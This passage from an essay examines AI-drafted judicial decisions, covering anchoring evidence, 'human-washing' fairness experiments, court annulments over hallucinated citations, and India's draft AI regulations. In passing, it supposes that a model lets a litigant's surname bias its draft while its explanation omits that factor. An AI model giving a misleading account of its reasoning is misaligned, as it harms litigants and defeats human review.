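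Studies that compare courts before and after they adopt a risk score give more encouraging results, but they are less reliable. Viljoen and colleagues (2019) combined 22 observational studies and found that the odds of incarceration fell by 37 percent and the odds of reoffending by 15 percent. In a court that had jailed 40 percent of defendants, that would reduce the share jailed to about 30 percent. But more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias in their design, and courts that adopt a risk score often change other things at the same time. Lawson and colleagues later reviewed 21 articles and found little evidence that the tools affected racial groups differently, but they also reported a shortage of good studies.

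In laboratory experiments where ordinary people predict reoffending, algorithmic advice again has a modest effect. Participants in one study changed their prediction in only 7 percent of cases after seeing the advice. In another, by Green and Chen (2019), the advice made people more accurate, but they still did significantly worse than the algorithm alone. It also affected their predictions about high-risk black and white defendants differently, so human review did not guarantee equal treatment.

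### Why a draft may be harder to resist than a score

All of this evidence concerns scores, most of them from fairly simple statistical formulas. A written draft is harder to reject than a score. A judge who disagrees with a risk score can ignore it and decide as she would have anyway. She can accept a draft by signing it, but if she disagrees, she has to write another opinion, which may take an afternoon, or at least ask the model for one.

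A draft also supplies arguments. A judge given only a rating of 8 out of 10 still has to look in the file for reasons to jail someone. A fluent opinion already contains a selection of facts, ordered to support its conclusion. If the surname led the model to describe a tenant's silence as evasive rather than confused, the judge may read the tenant's statement with that description in mind.

Judges might override drafts as readily as they override scores, but nobody can infer this from the bail trial. China's FaXin also puts judges under a pressure that the American judges didn't face, because it reports departures from its recommendations to a supervisor. A useful trial would give some judges biased drafts and other judges the same files without drafts, then compare the gaps in their rulings. The share of drafts that judges edit would be a poor substitute, because a judge can rewrite every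 paragraph without changing the outcome.

### A reviewer makes the process seem fair

Human review improves the appearance of fairness much more than it reduces bias. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2021) found that ordinary people consider proceedings before a machine less fair than the same proceedings before a human judge, a difference it calls the human-AI fairness gap.

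In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a human reviewer closes the fairness gap between human and AI judges. Across two experiments, 7,651 participants rated sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions made by a human, by an algorithm, or by a human who consulted an algorithm's recommendation and had the final say. The researchers also varied whether the human judge reviewed the case thoroughly or only briefly, according to NJB's seminar notice about the project, *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap*.

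Adding human review eliminated the gap, whether the review was minimal or careful. Chen and colleagues warn that this creates a risk of "human-washing", in which nominal oversight makes a flawed algorithm look legitimate. A court that wanted public acceptance at the lowest cost would have little reason to pay for a careful review.

The human reviewer closed the gap completely among white and conservative participants, but only partly among black liberals. The overall average therefore partly obscures the doubts of a group with good reason to worry about bias in criminal courts, since COMPAS produced more false positives for black defendants.

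Explanations can raise trust as well. Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 British adults to imagine losing a court case that a judge had decided with AI assistance. One group received no explanation, another learned how the AI worked, and a third learned how it had reached its recommendation. ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a press release from November 2026, gives the average answers on a seven-point scale:

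| | No explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the process is reliable | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Emotional trust in the process | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.33 to 4.46 |

The researchers attribute most of the increase to participants feeling that the court respected them. The gains are large but start from a low level. Even with an explanation, participants' confidence in the process was barely above the middle of the scale, and they still leaned towards appealing.

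These experiments measured how people felt about a process, and their trust can rise without any improvement in the rulings, so a court can't cite higher trust as evidence that its human reviewers work. A tenant who receives a clear explanation may drop an appeal that she should have won. If her surname influenced the ruling and the explanation leaves that out, as the loan and hiring tests suggest it often would, the explanation gives her confidence in a decision that wronged her. Fewer appeals would also give higher courts fewer chances to find mistakes. Explanations are still worth giving, because people who lose fairly benefit from understanding why.

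### The Quebec award

Courts have begun to ask whether the human who signed a decision really made it. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's article *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026), the Quebec Superior Court was the first court publicly reported to have cancelled an arbitration award over AI-generated reasoning, in *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026).

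Osman, a residential care provider for adults, claimed about C$1.2 million from a public health authority for beds it kept available between 2019 and 2022. The authority gave its final refusal in November 2021. An agreement with the care providers' association gave providers 90 days to send a written notice of disagreement, but the association didn't send Osman's until August 2024. The parties chose an arbitrator, Michel Jeanniot, from a list of ten. After a half-day hearing, he dismissed the claim because the notice was late.

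His award cited an article, three court decisions and an earlier arbitration award to support its reasoning. Nobody could find the article, and none of the decisions existed. The reference numbers for the court decisions led to unrelated cases. The award's only other case references were in passages summarising the parties' arguments.

Quebec courts can't cancel an award for an error of law, but they can cancel it if the arbitrator didn't follow the agreed procedure. Justice Martin Sheehan asked whether there had been a significant breach of that procedure, whether it undermined the integrity of the arbitration, and how far it affected the award. He reasoned that parties who choose an arbitrator are entitled to that person's decision. An arbitrator may use research assistants and limited help from AI, but can't hand over the decision itself.

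The health authority objected that there was no expert evidence of AI use. Sheehan answered that a civil case requires proof only on a balance of probabilities. Because every legal authority behind the arbitrator's reasoning was fictitious, Sheehan concluded that the arbitrator had delegated his power to decide and failed to review the result. He cancelled the award in April 2026 and gave the parties 60 days to choose a new arbitrator.

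The judgment is most persuasive on the writing of reasons. Sheehan relied on an observation in an earlier appeal ruling that judges often discover their first impression was wrong only when they try to justify it in writing. If that is right, giving judges finished drafts removes a check on their decisions that reading someone else's reasons may not replace.

It's less clear that the delegation changed the outcome. Sheehan thought it probably had, because a closer look at the cases might have led the arbitrator to reconsider. Yet he also cited a real appeal ruling that had enforced a 120-day notice clause against a contractor, so an arbitrator who did all the work himself could have reached the same result. But another arbitrator had decided the same issue differently, so the new arbitrator might decide either way.

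Sheehan was careful not to condemn every award that contains a false reference or some AI-generated text. The award could have stood under the same test if the AI had played a minor part or helped with a less important issue. Canadian courts have also accepted software where a person clearly made the decision. The Federal Court rejected complaints about Chinook, a spreadsheet tool that displays immigration files, because the evidence showed that officers had decided the applications.

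### *FJL v TGO*

In *FJL v TGO* (2026), a case in the High Court of South Africa, a divorced father wanted to move his two children from a private school to a cheaper public one. An acting judge ordered that the children stay at the private school, then made that order enforceable while the father tried to appeal. The father challenged the enforcement order before three judges.

Shortly before the hearing, his lawyers listed 11 discrepancies in the acting judge's second judgment. Some citations led to the wrong case, and some quotations mixed passages from different judgments. One cited case, "Lubbe v Volkswagon SA", did not exist. The mother's lawyers accepted the list, and both sides agreed that the errors hadn't come from her counsel's papers.

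All three judges upheld the order in July 2026, but for different reasons. Justice Wright, with Justice Mahosi's agreement, declined to discuss AI. They found it enough that the order was correct, and decided that it would be wrong to disrupt the children's schooling. Even the father's counsel had accepted that the errors didn't make the judgment void.

Justice Opperman wrote separately that AI was the most plausible explanation for the fictitious case, but did not find that the acting judge had used it. This was because the acting judge hadn't yet had a chance to answer, and a private conversation with him would have been improper. Opperman would have found a breach of the constitutional right to have a court decide one's dispute if a machine had been the true decision-maker. Opperman instead reassessed the order using real authorities, agreed that it should stand, and sent the matter to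 the Legal Practice Council, which disciplines lawyers.

Opperman also quoted a much stricter ruling that the Supreme Court of India made earlier that month in *Pooja Ramesh Singh v Jammu and Kashmir Bank*. Under that ruling, a decision is void "even if an iota" of hallucinated material enters it, whether or not the material affected the result. The Indian court cancelled a company tribunal's decision on this ground and sent the case back.

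The three approaches would treat an ordinary mistake differently. Suppose a judge signs the AI-drafted deposit ruling, and it cites one invented precedent on a side issue. In India the ruling would be void. On Sheehan's test an arbitrator's award with the same defect would probably survive, and Wright would ask whether the result was right. The Indian rule gives judges the strongest incentive to check citations, but it also makes a winning party start again because of an error that didn't affect the outcome.

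### When no fake case gives the model away

In both the Quebec and the South African case, invented authorities made people suspect that a machine had done the judge's work. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* asks of cases without such obvious errors, "how would you even be able to tell?" As models get better at citing real cases, delegation will be harder to detect. Arbitrators must also keep their deliberations secret, so the losing party normally can't demand to see the prompts.

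A biased draft with accurate citations would pass all three courts' tests. In India, it would not be void for containing invented material. In Quebec, a losing tenant would have no evidence to prove delegation. In South Africa, the result would stand if it was legally sound. These tests protect a litigant's right to a human decision, which is worth having, but they weren't designed to detect whether a surname changed the result.

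An older South African case shows how a decision-maker can keep real control over a draft someone else wrote. Milo (2026), in *The Honourable Mr Justice Claude*, recalls working as a trainee lawyer for an arbitrator, Peter Reynolds, in 1999. Reynolds told Milo his views on the dispute and how to structure the award. Milo wrote a first draft, and Reynolds made substantial changes. The losing company complained that Reynolds had delegated his decision. The Supreme Court of Appeal upheld the award because the parties had agreed to the assistance, and said that the final question was "whether the arbitrator exercised his own judgment in deciding the issues".

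Reynolds had formed his view before the draft existed, but in most AI systems, including the AAA's, the model drafts first and the human reacts. An arbitrator could copy Reynolds by recording a provisional decision before opening the draft. This should reduce anchoring, and it would give the court a record of how often the draft changed the arbitrator's mind. But it wouldn't remove the arbitrator's own biases, and the model would then write respectable legal reasons for whatever the arbitrator had decided.

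### India's draft rules

The Supreme Court of India's *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Courts, 2026* (2026) try to set out in advance which uses of AI in adjudication are permitted and which are prohibited. Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Beyond the Courtroom* calls the 57 regulations the most detailed such attempt by any judiciary. The court published them as a draft on 3 June and later extended the deadline for comments to 15 July. An article in the Hindi newspaper *Jagran* (2026) still described them as a draft in late November.

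Under the draft regulations, AI may only assist, and judges alone decide questions of law and fact. The Pioneer's *SC releases draft regulations on use of AI in courts* (2026) reports that regulation 20 forbids courts to reach any judgment, order or finding through an algorithm "alone", or to use AI to determine sentences or the credibility of witnesses. Bar and Bench's *Lawyers can use AI if* reports that courts may still use AI for research, drafting and translation, but not to predict bail outcomes. The draft would therefore prohibit courts from using the American risk scores.

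The word "alone" leaves a large gap, because a judge who reads a draft for two minutes and signs it hasn't left the decision to the algorithm alone, at least on paper. The draft regulations define human involvement more strictly, as mandatory review and verification with a person holding final authority. But regulation 8 requires only reasonable care to verify an AI's output. It also allows the responsible officer to skip verification after recording reasons in writing, and an overworked judge could probably find reasons to do so.

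The rule on opaque systems is also hard to reconcile with the permission to draft. DSCI's *Brief on Draft Regulations for Use of AI in Courts, 2026* reports a ban on "black box" systems wherever liberty or legal rights may be at stake. The regulations define a black box as a system, typically one that uses deep learning, whose decision-making nobody can explain by identifiable rules or factors. Current language models seem to fit that definition, and nearly every judgment affects somebody's legal rights, so the ban, read literally, would cover almost any model that drafts judgments. A model's ability to explain itself on request may not exempt it, because the written explanation may not describe how the model actually reached its output.

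The draft regulations are firmer about responsibility. A judge who issues a plainly wrong or harmful decision can't escape blame by pointing to a hallucination or to the opacity of the system. This gives judges a good reason to check what they can, but it doesn't help them notice a factor that the AI's draft decision omits. A judge could therefore be responsible for a bias that careful reading would not have revealed. The more promising provisions on bias are regulation 6, which bars systems that discriminate on grounds such as caste, religion, sex or language, and regulation 9, which requires regular audits and procedures for detecting and correcting bias. Auditors could run the same file under two surnames, which a judge with one draft decision and a full list of cases has no time to do.
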